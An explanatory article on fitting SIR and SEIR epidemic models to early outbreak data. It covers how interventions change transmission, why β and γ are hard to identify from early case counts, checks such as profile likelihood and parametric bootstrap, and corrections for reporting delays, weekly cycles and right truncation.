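# Fitting SIR Models to Early Outbreak Data When Interventions Change Transmission

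## The SIR model and what its parameters mean

The SIR model is a set of three equations describing how an infectious disease spreads through a population. It sorts people into three groups: susceptible, infectious and removed, where "removed" means recovered with immunity or dead. Kermack and McKendrick worked out the theory behind it in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (1927), partly to settle whether an epidemic ends only when nobody is left to infect. Many models that epidemiologists use today add more groups.

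Early in an outbreak, analysts often fit the model to the first weeks of case counts by searching for parameter values that bring its curve close to the counts. They then use the fitted model to estimate how contagious the disease is, when cases will peak and how many people will catch it. The fitted values describe spread under the conditions of those weeks, which usually change soon afterwards as governments take measures such as closing schools and people choose to avoid each other. How badly these changes distort the estimates depends on what each parameter represents.

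### The equations

In a population of N people, let S, I and R be the number in each group. (The group R is unrelated to the reproduction numbers R0 and Rt, which unhelpfully share its letter.) Then

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The term βSI/N appears twice because everyone who leaves the susceptible group enters the infectious one. The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. Only a share S/N can still catch the disease, so the actual number is βS/N, and the I infectious people together cause βSI/N new infections a day. The term γI is the number of people who leave the infectious group each day. With a removal rate γ of 0.07 per day, roughly 7% of infectious people leave the group each day, and the average infectious period is 1/γ, a little over 14 days.

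These terms carry strong assumptions. Kermack and McKendrick restricted their analysis to a population in which everyone starts out equally susceptible and one infection confers complete immunity. The infection term also assumes that everyone mixes evenly with everyone else, and the constant γ means that a person's chance of recovering tomorrow is the same on the second day of illness as on the twentieth. Barz, Furlanetto and Sasse (2026) point out in *Compartmental Epidemiological Models* that these assumptions ignore differences in age, location, social ties and behaviour, which they regard as defensible for a first approximation in a large population.

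Some authors write the infection term as βSI rather than βSI/N, with S and I as head counts. The two forms are equivalent for a fixed population, but their values of β differ by a factor of N, so anyone borrowing a published value needs to know which form it came from.

### Early growth and R0

At the start of an outbreak nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to

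dI/dt ≈ (β − γ)I

The solution is exponential growth, I(t) = I(0)e^(rt), with growth rate r = β − γ. The number of infectious people doubles every (ln 2)/r days.

The basic reproduction number R0 is the average number of people one case infects in a fully susceptible population before behaviour changes. In the SIR model a case infects β people a day for an average of 1/γ days, so R0 = β/γ. Substituting this into the growth rate gives r = γ(R0 − 1), or R0 = 1 + r/γ. Infections grow if R0 is above 1 and die out if it is below 1.

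For example, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) consider a city of 10 million people with one initial infection, β = 0.21 per day and γ = 0.07 per day. They chose these values to approximate the coronavirus epidemic in New York City before the lockdown of March 2020. The growth rate is 0.14 per day, so infections double about every five days, and R0 is 3. By day 60, about 4,450 people are infectious.

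R0 alone does not determine how fast an outbreak grows. *Bayesian Inference in Epidemic Modelling* (Okolie, 2026) uses β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, which also gives R0 = 3. But the growth rate is 0.2 per day and the doubling time is three and a half days, because each case causes its infections over 10 days instead of 14.

### The peak and the final size

The number of infectious people stops rising when new infections equal removals. Setting dI/dt to zero gives βS/N = γ, so the peak comes when the susceptible share of the population has fallen to 1/R0, which is one third in the example.

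The height of the peak takes one more step. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time from the problem. Writing s and i for the susceptible and infectious shares of the population,

di/ds = −1 + 1/(R0 s)

An outbreak that starts with almost everyone susceptible begins at s ≈ 1 and i ≈ 0, and integrating from there gives

i = 1 − s + (ln s)/R0

Putting s = 1/R0 into this gives the infectious share at the peak, 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0. For R0 = 3, this share is 30%, or 3 million people in the example.

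The same relation gives the final size, the share z of the population that catches the infection before the epidemic ends. At the end i is zero and s is 1 − z, which leaves

1 − z = e^(−R0 z)

The equation can't be solved for z in elementary terms, but Faris (2021), in *The SIR model of an epidemic*, solves it numerically by starting from z = 1 − 1/R0, computing 1 − e^(−R0 z), and using each result as the next z. With R0 = 3, the successive values are 0.667, 0.865, 0.925, 0.938 and 0.940, and they settle at 94%. For R0 = 2, Faris gives a peak of 15% and a final size of 80%.

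About 6% of the city therefore escapes infection. Kermack and McKendrick had found that an epidemic can end while susceptible people remain, even if the pathogen hasn't become less virulent. Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, explain that the epidemic ends because the number of infectious people declines, not because susceptible people run out completely. The final size is still well above the two thirds infected by the peak, since 3 million people are infectious at the peak and infections continue as that number falls.

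The equations have no simple formula for I as a function of time, so the dates come from solving them numerically. For the example city they give:

| Day | Infectious now | New infections per day | Infected so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4,450 | 930 | 6,700 |
| 80 | 72,000 | 15,000 | 108,000 |
| 111 | 2.4 million | 290,000 | 4.1 million |
| 120 | 3.0 million | 220,000 | 6.5 million |
| End | 0 | 0 | 9.4 million |

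By day 80, only about 1% of the city has been infected. Nearly all the infections occur in the following two months.

The choice of numerical method can change the results considerably. The crudest method updates the three groups once a day. In the example, it gives about 2,600 infectious people on day 60 instead of 4,450, because growth compounds daily rather than continuously. Barz and colleagues compare daily updating with a differential-equation solver, using values typical of measles (β = 1.5 and γ = 0.12). Daily updating gives a peak of 83% of the population on day 11, while the solver gives a peak of 72% on day 8, which matches the 72% from the peak formula.

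### Behaviour inside the transmission rate

Barz and colleagues build the infection term from the rate at which a person makes contacts, the chance that a given contact is infectious, and the chance that such a contact passes on the disease. The chance that a contact is infectious is I/N, which is already in the equations, so β is the contact rate multiplied by the probability of transmission per contact. That probability depends largely on the pathogen, though masks or ventilation can lower it. The contact rate depends on how people live, so an intervention that keeps people apart changes β itself.

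A survey from the first British lockdown indicates how large the change might be. Jarvis, Van Zandvoort and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the impact of physical distance measures on the transmission of COVID-19*, asked 1,356 UK adults in late March 2020 whom they had met the day before. The average was 2.8 contacts, compared with 10.8 in a similar pre-pandemic survey. Taking 2.6 as the reproduction number before the measures, they estimated that the drop would bring it to 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.89). They calculated this from contacts rather than measuring transmission, and assumed that the infectious period and the risk per contact did not change. The lockdown order may not have caused the whole drop, since people had begun keeping their distance some days before it.

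Interventions can also change γ. If health workers find and isolate infected people quickly, those people stop infecting others sooner, which raises the removal rate in the model even though nobody recovers faster.

R0 therefore depends on both the pathogen and how people in a particular place live, as Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) stress in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*. The textbook range for measles, 12 to 18, comes from data collected in the United States in 1912–1928 and in England and Wales in 1944–1979, but a 2017 review that they cite found feasible values from 3.7 to 203.3. An R0 estimate applies to a particular place and period, and by definition to the time before anyone responded to the outbreak.

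For any later date the relevant quantity is the effective reproduction number Rt, the average number of people whom one case infects given current immunity and behaviour. In the SIR model

Rt = (β/γ) × (S/N)

with β at its current value. Infections grow while Rt is above 1. In the example Rt starts at 3, and it reaches 1 once two thirds of the city have caught the infection. It also reaches 1 if people cut their contacts by two thirds while almost everyone is still susceptible. Growth stops in both cases, after 6.7 million infections in the first and possibly after a few thousand in the second.

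### Incidence, prevalence and reported cases

Prevalence, I in the equations, is the number of people infectious at a given moment. Incidence, βSI/N, is the number of new infections per unit of time. In the early phase of the example, daily incidence is about 0.21 times prevalence, so both grow at the same rate. Incidence later peaks near day 111 at about 290,000 infections a day, but prevalence keeps rising for another nine days because new infections still outnumber removals.

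It is therefore a mistake to fit the model's I curve to daily new cases, though the error may not show at first. While growth is exponential, a wrong starting number can compensate for the difference in level. Once the data approach the peak, the fit can account for the nine-day gap only by distorting β and γ.

Case reports don't directly measure either quantity. Melikechi and colleagues model daily confirmed cases, hospital admissions and deaths using past incidence. Each day's count is the sum of earlier days' infections, weighted by the probability of that delay between infection and counting, and multiplied by the share of infections that are ever counted. For confirmed cases, this share is the ascertainment. If it is one in four, the 930 people infected on day 60 yield about 230 reports, spread over the following days or weeks.

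### Adding a latent period

In many diseases a newly infected person cannot infect others straight away. The SEIR model adds a group E for people in this latent period, who leave it at rate σ, so that the period lasts 1/σ days on average:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

dR/dt = γI

R0 is still β/γ, because people in E infect nobody and all of them later become infectious. The final-size equation also still holds, because the equations for S and R are unchanged. But the epidemic grows more slowly. With β and γ as in the example and a latent period of three days, the growth rate falls from 0.14 to about 0.094 per day, and the doubling time lengthens to more than seven days.

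In practice the inference usually runs the other way, from an observed growth rate to R0. Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, derives the SEIR relation

R0 = (1 + r/σ)(1 + r/γ)

Growth of 0.14 per day with a 14-day infectious period implies an R0 of 3 in the SIR model. With the three-day latent period added, the same growth implies 4.3. When people infect others during their illness can matter even more. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* gives the formula R0 = e^(rT) for when everyone passes the infection on after the same interval T. If T is 1/γ, the average interval in the SIR model, R0 is 7.4. All of these calculations use the same growth rate, so an R0 is hard to interpret without its model and assumed intervals.

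### What fitting does

To fit the model, an analyst picks trial values for β and γ, and often for the initial number of infections, solves the equations, and compares the resulting curve with the data. A computer repeats this with new values until it finds the curve closest to the data. In least squares, that is the curve with the smallest sum of squared differences from the data. Barz and colleagues use this method on a 1978 influenza outbreak at an English boarding school with 763 pupils, treating the number confined to bed each day as prevalence. The fitted curve tracks the peak well and runs slightly below the counts in the tail. A closed school with a daily count of the sick suits the model unusually well.

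Maximum likelihood assumes a distribution for the noise and chooses the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Okolie shows that this is the same as least squares if the errors are independent and normally distributed with constant variance. Constant variance suits case counts badly, because counts vary more on a day with 2,000 expected cases than on a day with 20. Huang and Morris describe a common alternative, the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and Ma recommends the negative binomial when counts vary more than that. The choice affects the parameter estimates as well as their error bars. Ma fitted exponential growth to one simulated epidemic twice, once to the raw counts and once to their logarithms, and got different growth rates because the fit to raw counts gives more weight to the later, larger numbers.

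Bayesian fitting combines the data with a prior, which describes the parameter values considered plausible beforehand, and returns a range of credible values rather than a single best one. Okolie tests it on a simulated outbreak among 1,000 people, with a true β of 0.3, a true γ of 0.1 and random noise added to the daily prevalence. The method estimates β at 0.300, γ at 0.102 and R0 at 2.95, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for R0. However, the 60 days of data cover the whole rise, the peak and most of the decline. An analyst in the first weeks of a real outbreak has data only from the rise, which are enough to estimate the growth rate β − γ well but give little information about β and γ separately.

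## What the first weeks of data can determine

While an outbreak grows exponentially, its daily case counts lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so they determine only a slope and a height. The slope gives the growth rate, r = β − γ. The height depends on how many people were infected at the start, how fast they infected others, and what share of infections was officially counted. An SIR fit to the first weeks therefore has more unknowns than the data can determine, even if transmission stays constant and the model is exactly right.

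### Three epidemics with the same beginning

In the example city, infections grow at 0.14 per day, and any pair with β − γ = 0.14 reproduces that growth. The table compares the original pair with two others. Each epidemic starts with one infectious person in a population of 10 million.

| β | γ | Infectious period | R0 | Infectious on day 60 | Infectious on day 80 | Peak day | Infectious at peak | Final size |
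|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.05 | 20 days | 3.8 | 4,450 | 72,000 | 123 | 39% | 98% |
| 0.21 | 0.07 | 14 days | 3 | 4,450 | 72,000 | 120 | 30% | 94% |
| 0.34 | 0.20 | 5 days | 1.7 | 4,450 | 70,000 | 110 | 10% | 69% |

On day 80 the three curves are within about 3% of each other. Six weeks later, the number of people infectious at once has peaked at 3.9 million in the first city and only 1 million in the third. The peak dates differ much less than the peak sizes, because most of the time before the peak is exponential growth, which all three share.

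The curves separate only once the number of susceptible people falls noticeably. The growth rate at any moment is βS/N − γ, so the same drop in susceptible people slows the epidemic more when β is large. The third epidemic also uses up susceptible people faster, because its infectious period is short and it takes more new infections to keep the same number of people infectious.

Daily new infections differ among the three epidemics from the start, because incidence is β times prevalence. On day 60 they number about 840, 930 and 1,510. An analyst could work out β from these figures if they knew the ascertainment and knew that the outbreak began with exactly one case on day 0, but in practice both are uncertain. All three epidemics produce about 230 reports that day if ascertainment is 27%, 25% and 15% respectively. Moving the first case slightly earlier or later can also make the report counts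 match.

Melikechi and colleagues work out how much the curve moves when the parameters do. Early on, with S/N close to 1, the number of people infected by day t is

(β/r) × I(0) × (e^(rt) − 1)

The effect of a change in r grows over time because r is multiplied by t inside the exponential, while a change in β that leaves r unchanged only rescales the curve. In the example, raising β alone by 0.01 adds about 78% to the infections by day 60, but raising γ by the same amount as well reduces the increase to only 5%. They find that, among all small parameter changes of a given size, changing β and γ by equal amounts alters the curve least, and that this approximation holds until roughly 80% of the way to the peak.

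### Structural and practical identifiability

A parameter is structurally identifiable if continuous, noise-free data would determine it uniquely. It is practically identifiable if an analyst can estimate it precisely from the limited, noisy data available. *Comparative Analysis of Practical Identifiability Methods for an SEIR Model* (Saucedo, Laubmeier and colleagues, 2024) defines a whole model as structurally identifiable if no two different parameter sets produce the same observed curve at every time.

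The SIR model meets this condition. Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke (2026), in *Ambiguity in identifying parameters of an SIR model*, prove it using the two ends of the epidemic curve. At the beginning, incidence grows at the rate (R0 − 1)γ. At the end it falls at the rate (1 − R0 s∞)γ, where s∞ is the share of the population that escapes infection. Dividing the second by the first removes γ:

decay rate / growth rate = (1 − R0 s∞)/(R0 − 1)

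The final-size equation makes s∞ a function of R0 alone, so the ratio of the growth and decline rates determines R0, and the growth rate then determines γ. Ascertainment doesn't matter if it is constant, because multiplying all the counts by the same number leaves both rates unchanged. The three epidemics in the table eventually decline at about 0.045, 0.058 and 0.095 per day. These rates would distinguish them easily, but an analyst can't measure them in the first weeks because the decline hasn't started.

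Even perfect data can be insufficient when a model includes realistic unknowns. In *Identifiability in epidemic models with prior immunity and under-reporting*, Bergström, Favero and Britton (2025) consider an SIR epidemic with known γ, in which a share π of people are immune beforehand and a share p of infections is reported. Two sets of values for β, π and p give exactly the same curve of reported infections, from beginning to end, whenever they have the same β/p and the same β(1 − π).

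In the paper's example, β is 1.9 and γ is 1, so R0 is 1.9, while 30% of people are already immune and 40% of infections are reported. An analyst who assumes that nobody was immune can match the curve perfectly with an R0 of 1.33 and a reporting share of 28%. (The paper gives 1.14 and 24% for this case, but those values don't satisfy its conditions.) The value 1.33 is actually the effective reproduction number at the start, but the analyst can't tell from the fit that it isn't R0.

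Survey data can make it possible to estimate R0. Bergström and colleagues simulated 100 epidemics in a population of 10,000, assuming that researchers tested 1,000 people for immunity at the start. Combined with the early growth rate and the final number of reported cases, the survey gave an average R0 estimate of 1.90, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The standard deviation was three times as large if researchers instead surveyed people at the peak to learn what share of infections had been reported, because fewer people are infectious at the peak than were immune at the start. Both methods require the final number of reported cases, so neither can be used in the first weeks.

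### Fits to simulated outbreaks

Researchers can measure practical identifiability by simulating an outbreak with known parameters and trying to recover them. Sauer, Berry and colleagues (2021) did this for the SEIR model in *Identifiability of Infection Model Parameters Early in an Epidemic*. They fitted either days 0–50 or days 50–100 of a 100-day epidemic, running the fit 1,000 times from different starting guesses. More than 95% of the runs on the later window recovered the transmission rate, latent period and infectious period to within 0.1%, while estimates from the earlier window scattered widely. The simulated epidemic had no random noise in this test, so the failure came from the shape of the early curve. A Bayesian method also failed on the early window and succeeded on the later one.

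In the three-dimensional space of SEIR parameters, the best-fitting 1% of 10,000 random trials lay almost exactly on a surface where every point has the same growth rate. Fixing the infectious period at its true value reduced the surface to a curve, along which β and the latent period could still compensate for each other. Determining β required the true values of both periods, whereas one outside value is enough in the SIR model.

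To test the SIR model with noisy data, Melikechi and colleagues simulated the example city 1,000 times with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07. They fitted each set of daily infections by maximum likelihood, using data up to a time when more than half the population had been infected. The estimates of β and γ lay close to a line along which β − γ hardly varied, but the estimates of R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01 (the true value was 3).

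The width of that range depends on the noise, which they chose for illustration. Their formula gives it a standard deviation of about 32,000 cases on every day of the epidemic. That is roughly a tenth of daily infections near the peak but more than 30 times the 930 infections on day 60, so the early counts contributed almost nothing to the fit.

A second calculation in the same paper uses only the first 60 days and lets the noise grow with the epidemic. It measures how far the parameters can move along the line before a statistical test at the 5% level would detect the change half the time. With a true R0 of 3, the limits are R0 values of about 2.2 and 6.7. The noise is again large. The paper describes it as 20% of new cases, but the formula sets it at 20% of the number infectious, which in this outbreak is about equal to a full day's new infections. With noise a fifth of that size, the same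 formula gives limits of 2.8 and 3.3. An analyst shouldn't expect such precision, because the calculation assumes that the starting number and the ascertainment are known, which allows β to be estimated from the height of the curve.

Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, followed how knowledge builds up day by day. They simulated noisy daily measurements of prevalence and calculated how much more probable the true value of each quantity became, on average, once a Bayesian analyst had seen the data. The initial susceptible share was unknown, along with β and γ. They describe three phases:

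- During exponential growth, the analyst learns the growth rate and little else. After five days the true growth rate was more than 25 times as probable as before.
- As infections begin to level off, the data become informative about the height and date of the peak.
- After the peak, infections decline at a rate that approaches γ. The analyst gradually learns γ, which rules out many of the remaining combinations of β and the initial susceptible share.

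R0 and the final size were nearly as hard to estimate as the individual parameters. Although R0 carries much the same information about an epidemic as the growth rate, combinations of β and γ that fit equally well share a growth rate but differ in R0. Averaging over them therefore gives a precise growth rate and an imprecise R0. Case and colleagues recommend using growth rates for a first look at an outbreak because they are more reliable.

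Five days is not a general rule. Their simulated outbreak grew at 0.55 per day, four times as fast as the example city's, and began with 1% of the population infectious, a share they assumed the analyst knew. When they varied the parameters, milder outbreaks were generally harder to learn about, despite providing more days of data before the peak.

### Fits to real outbreaks

Melikechi and colleagues also fitted the SIR model to New York City's reported cases from 29 February to 14 March 2020. Assuming that the city detected 5% of infections, they obtained β = 4.82, γ = 4.22 and R0 = 1.14. A γ of 4.22 per day means that people were infectious for less than six hours on average, which is not believable for COVID-19. The fitting procedure does not rule this out, because it only requires that β and γ have the right difference and produce a curve of the right height.

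Their results for other assumed detection rates show the same thing:

| Assumed ascertainment | β | γ | β − γ | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.69 | 19.03 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 5% | 4.82 | 4.22 | 0.60 | 1.14 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.58 | 0.62 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 2.35 |
| 25% | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 3.58 |

The growth rate barely changes down the table, but R0 more than triples. Above an ascertainment of 5%, β is nearly inversely proportional to ascertainment, so doubling the assumed value from 10% to 20% halves β. The product of β and ascertainment sets the height of the curve, and γ then takes whatever value gives the observed slope. An analyst who reported only the fit with 25% ascertainment would have a plausible R0 and a plausible infectious period of four days, but both would result from the assumed ascertainment. Even the growth rate of 0.6 is a doubtful measure of how fast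 infections grew, because the city was expanding its testing during those two weeks.

A longer series helps less than the theory of perfect data might suggest. Shayak and colleagues fitted the SIR model to 84 days of smoothed daily cases from New York City's Omicron wave, covering the rise, the peak and most of the decline. They left the starting number of infections and the ascertainment rate as free parameters. One fit has an infectious period of 2.9 days and an R0 of 1.5, and another has an infectious period of 25.6 days and an R0 of 5.5. The two curves nearly coincide on a graph. The error relative to the data is 6.4% for the first fit and 5.9% for the second, although the second has an implausibly long infectious period.

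The two fits to the same reports have nearly equal growth rates, 0.174 and 0.175 per day, but 41% of the population escapes infection in the first and less than 1% does in the second. Shayak and colleagues applied their decay-to-growth ratio to the same wave and got a third result, an R0 of 3.5 with an infectious period of 10 days. The ratio gives R0 exactly in perfect SIR data, but here it depends on slopes read off a real curve.

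The same ambiguity appears even in data generated by the model itself, so it does not require a mismatch between a simple model and a real city. Shayak and colleagues simulated a complete, noise-free SIR epidemic with an R0 of 2 and an infectious period of 7 days, then refitted the other parameters with the period fixed at wrong values. A period of 10 days gave an R0 of 2.4 with a fitting error of 0.7%, and a period of 20 days gave an R0 of 3.8 with a fitting error of 1.2%. The curves differed visibly only in the late tail, where real counts are small and noisy.

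### Converting the growth rate into R0

The early curve determines r but not γ, so analysts usually take γ from other sources. Clinical studies can show how long infected people remain infectious, and contact tracing can show how long it takes one case to infect the next. The SIR relation R0 = 1 + r/γ then converts the growth rate into R0. With outside evidence on the infectious period, an analyst could choose between the three epidemics in the first table. The same evidence would have immediately shown that the New York fit was wrong.

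For a disease with a latent period, the SEIR relation R0 = (1 + r/σ)(1 + r/γ) applies instead. With three days of latency, the example's R0 is about 4.3 rather than 3. To stop growth while nearly everyone is susceptible, a city must cut transmission by 1 − 1/R0, which is 67% for an R0 of 3 and 77% for 4.3.

Part of that increase comes from a longer generation interval, the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. In these models its mean is 1/γ without a latent period and 1/σ + 1/γ with one, so adding three days of latency to a 14-day infectious period lengthens the mean interval from 14 days to 17. If contact tracing had given a mean interval of 14 days, including three days of latency, the infectious period would be about 11 days and R0 about 3.7. The analyst therefore needs to know whether an outside study measured the infectious period or the generation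 interval, because the same 14-day value leads to different estimates of R0 once the model has a latent period.

Converting the growth rate to R0 requires an infectious period from outside the case data, and that value usually contributes most of the uncertainty in R0. If the growth rate is known to within 10% and the infectious period is fixed at 14 days, R0 lies between 2.8 and 3.2. If the growth rate is known exactly but the infectious period could be anywhere from 10 to 20 days, R0 lies between 2.4 and 3.8. An interval that reflects only the scatter in the case counts leaves out the uncertainty in the infectious period.

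Values taken from outside the outbreak data can also be wrong. Melikechi and colleagues prefer to import γ rather than β because they regard γ as a property of the pathogen, independent of how people behave. But they also count quarantine as a way of leaving the infectious group, and quarantine depends on policy. A γ measured where health workers isolated cases quickly may be too high for a city where isolation is slower. While an epidemic is growing, most infected people caught the disease recently, so pairs of cases with short intervals between them are over-represented among those that tracers have found. Unless researchers correct for this, they will underestimate both the interval and R0. Bergström and colleagues also warn that wrong assumptions about the generation interval can bias estimates considerably.

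The conversion can't correct an inaccurate growth rate either. It assumes that reported cases grow at the same rate as infections, which is false if either testing or reporting delays change during the fitting window.

### Checks that an analyst can run

Two tests give a better indication of whether the parameters are right than a good fit or a single optimiser run that converges, neither of which is evidence that they are. Both tests need only the model and the fitting code.

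The first is a profile likelihood. To profile γ, the analyst:

1. fixes γ at one value, say 0.05 per day;
2. refits all the other parameters and records the best likelihood;
3. repeats this for a range of values, such as 0.05 to 0.20;
4. plots the best likelihood against γ.

If the profile likelihood for γ has a sharp peak, the data determine γ, and if it is flat, every γ in the plotted range fits the data equally well. A common 95% confidence interval includes every value whose profile log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. With early data from the example city, and with the initial number of infections also estimated, the profile for γ would be nearly flat. A profile for the growth rate r, made by rewriting β as r + γ, would have a sharp peak at 0.14.

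The refitted parameters are also worth plotting, since they show which parameters compensate for one another. Shayak and colleagues did an equivalent analysis of the Omicron wave using least-squares error, fixing the infectious period at values from 2 to 30 days. The relative error changed by less than 0.006 over a wide range of periods, while R0 rose almost linearly with the infectious period, as R0 = 1 + r/γ implies.

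The second test is to simulate data with known parameters and refit the model. Saucedo and colleagues did this for the SEIR model. They chose true parameters, solved the equations, and generated 10,000 artificial data sets by adding random noise. They fitted the model to each one and calculated the average percentage error in each parameter, then repeated this with noise levels from 0 to 30%. A parameter passed if its average error was no larger than the noise level. They tested epidemics observed past the peak and others cut off before it. Including data from the peak improved identifiability, as did more frequent observations. Daily or weekly new cases worked better than cumulative totals.

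Saucedo and colleagues started each fit from the true parameter values to prevent the optimiser from stopping at a poor solution. Those values are unknown in a real outbreak, and starting from them could make a parameter look easier to recover than it is. An analyst using this method should instead start the fits from many scattered points, which is a fairer test. It also makes sense to repeat the simulation with several parameter sets that match the observed growth rate, because the best-fitting set may be far from the true values.

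With real data, the simulation can start from the fitted model, a method known as the parametric bootstrap. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, use it to calculate a practical identifiability index. They generate 300 artificial data sets from the fitted curve, refit each one, and take the interval that contains the middle 95% of the estimates. The index is

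log10(upper bound / lower bound)

An index of 1 means the upper bound is ten times the lower one. A parameter is called tightly constrained if its index is below 0.1, where the bounds differ by a factor of less than about 1.26, and poorly constrained if its index is 1 or above. An interval for R0 from 1.88 to 5.01 has an index of 0.43. Because the index has no units, an analyst can use it to compare how tightly a rate and a proportion are constrained, or to compare this week's fit with last week's.

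In the simulations, β was well constrained early in an SIR epidemic if γ was known. Estimating both raised the index, especially for γ. With the SEIR model and three unknown parameters, the index typically fell below 1 only after 30 to 70 days of data. Adding daily counts of infectious and recovered people to the new-case data lowered the index substantially, which suggests using it to decide what further data to collect.

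They also applied the index to the 1918 influenza epidemic in San Francisco, using an SEIR model with unreported infections. With Poisson noise, most parameters became tightly constrained as the fitting window lengthened. With negative binomial noise, which allows for greater variability, the lower bound for γ reached zero when all 63 days were included, making the index infinite. Whether a parameter appears to be identified can therefore depend on the noise model.

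A low index can also mislead. In the simulations, 104 combinations of model, noise and parameter were tightly constrained, but in 27 of them the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time. The index also treats each parameter separately, so it can't show that β and γ are uncertain only because they trade off against each other. A profile likelihood or a scatter plot of the refitted pairs shows this directly.

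A Bayesian fit also needs a comparison between the prior and the posterior. If the credible range for γ after fitting looks much like the prior, the case counts have added little information about γ, and the R0 estimate depends mainly on the prior. Case and colleagues note that in their simulations, sensible limits on the parameters can account for some of the early narrowing of the estimates that an analyst might attribute to the data.

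To show how the remaining uncertainty affects a forecast, the analyst should vary the parameters together, keeping the growth rate fixed. Sauer and colleagues took an SEIR parameter set with the right growth rate but the wrong individual values, and changed its parameters at random by about 10%. The resulting epidemics diverged widely. When they instead changed the latent and infectious periods by 10% and recalculated β to preserve the growth rate, the curves stayed much closer to the true epidemic. They suggest, based on informal observation, that this works when the starting values are within about 20% of the truth.

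These checks all assume that the model is correct. Simulate-and-refit exercises generate data from the same equations they fit, and a profile likelihood compares parameter values only within the chosen model. If β changed halfway through the fitting window, a constant-β model could still produce a low index and a sharp profile around a wrong value.

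## Preparing the case counts

The SIR equations describe infections on the day they happen, but case reports record them late, often by a week or more, and never include all of them. Unless the analyst corrects for these differences or builds them into the model, the fitted parameters will reflect them as well as the epidemic itself.

### The delay from infection to report

Suppose every detected case in the example city takes ten days to reach the database. The cases reported on day 60 are then people infected on day 50, when there were about 230 new infections rather than the 930 on day 60. If the city detects one infection in four, it reports 58 cases. A constant delay shifts the whole curve later without changing its shape, so an analyst who ignores the delay still gets the right growth rate but underestimates current infections fourfold and expects the peak ten days too late.

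If the delay from infection to report changes during the fitting window, it biases the estimated growth rate. Suppose the delay falls from ten days to five over two weeks. The first and last reports are then 14 days apart, but the infections behind them are 19 days apart. A true growth rate of 0.14 per day appears as 0.14 × 19/14 = 0.19, and R0 comes out at 3.7 instead of 3. Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020) suspect in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve* that shortening delays inflated some of the high early estimates for COVID-19.

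Real delays also vary from person to person, which spreads each day's infections over many report dates. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* compares three ways of recovering the infection curve:

- Shifting the whole series back by the average delay works tolerably if delays are short and fairly uniform.
- Subtracting a randomly drawn delay from each report date is worse, because it spreads the infections out a second time.
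- Deconvolution, which searches for the infection curve most likely to have produced the reports, recovers peaks and sudden changes best, but it is sensitive to errors in the assumed delays.

For an SIR fit, it is usually simpler to run the model forwards, as Melikechi and colleagues did, and compare its predicted reports with the real ones.

All of these methods need a good estimate of the delays, and early data make delays look too short. In *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*, Overton, Stage and colleagues (2020) estimated the incubation period (the time from infection to symptoms) from 65 people who had left Wuhan and fallen ill by 20 January 2020. The uncorrected average was 3.5 days. People infected shortly before the cutoff could appear in the data only if they fell ill quickly, and correcting for this raised the average to 4.7 days.

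### Weekly cycles

Laboratories and offices slow down at weekends, so reports dip every seven days. This dip biases the fitted growth rate even when the window covers a whole number of weeks. Suppose that weekend counts in the example city are half what they should be, and an analyst fits a straight line to the logarithms of 14 daily counts. If the window runs from Monday to Sunday, the low counts fall at the end of each week, and the estimated growth rate is 0.11 per day, which gives an R0 of 2.6. If it runs from Saturday to Friday, the estimated growth rate is 0.17 per day, which gives an R0 of 3.4.

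Fitting weekly totals removes the day-of-week reporting cycle but leaves fewer data points. An analyst can instead keep the daily counts and give each day of the week its own reporting factor in the model. A seven-day moving average also removes most of the cycle, and *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* smooths its data before deconvolution for this reason. But neighbouring averages share six of their seven days, so an analyst can't treat their errors as independent.

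### The incomplete last days

Many health agencies list cases by the date of first symptoms or of the test, which is closer to the date of infection than the reporting date is. The most recent days in such a series are incomplete because some cases from those days are not in the database yet. Epidemiologists call this right truncation, and it makes a growing epidemic look as if it is slowing down.

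In the following example, the number of people falling ill grows at 0.14 per day. Doctors report 40% of cases on the day symptoms start, 40% a day later and 20% the day after that. On Thursday evening the database contains:

| Symptoms began | Reported same day | One day later | Two days later | Total so far | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Tuesday | 46 | 46 | 23 | 115 | 115 |
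| Wednesday | 53 | 53 | – | 106 | 132 |
| Thursday | 61 | – | – | 61 | 152 |

The counts reported so far fall by almost half between Tuesday and Thursday, although the true numbers are rising by 15% a day. Incomplete counts can have a large effect on a fit. If the last four days of a 14-day series are 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% complete, a straight line fitted to the log counts gives a growth rate of 0.06 and an R0 of 1.8.

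Nowcasting estimates the missing reports from past delays. The complete rows for Monday and Tuesday show that 40% of cases arrive on the first day and 80% by the second. Dividing Thursday's 61 cases by 0.4 gives about 152, and dividing Wednesday's 106 by 0.8 gives about 132. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides software for a version of this method that also uses the incomplete rows. The software measures uncertainty by repeating the nowcast for past dates and comparing the results with the final counts.

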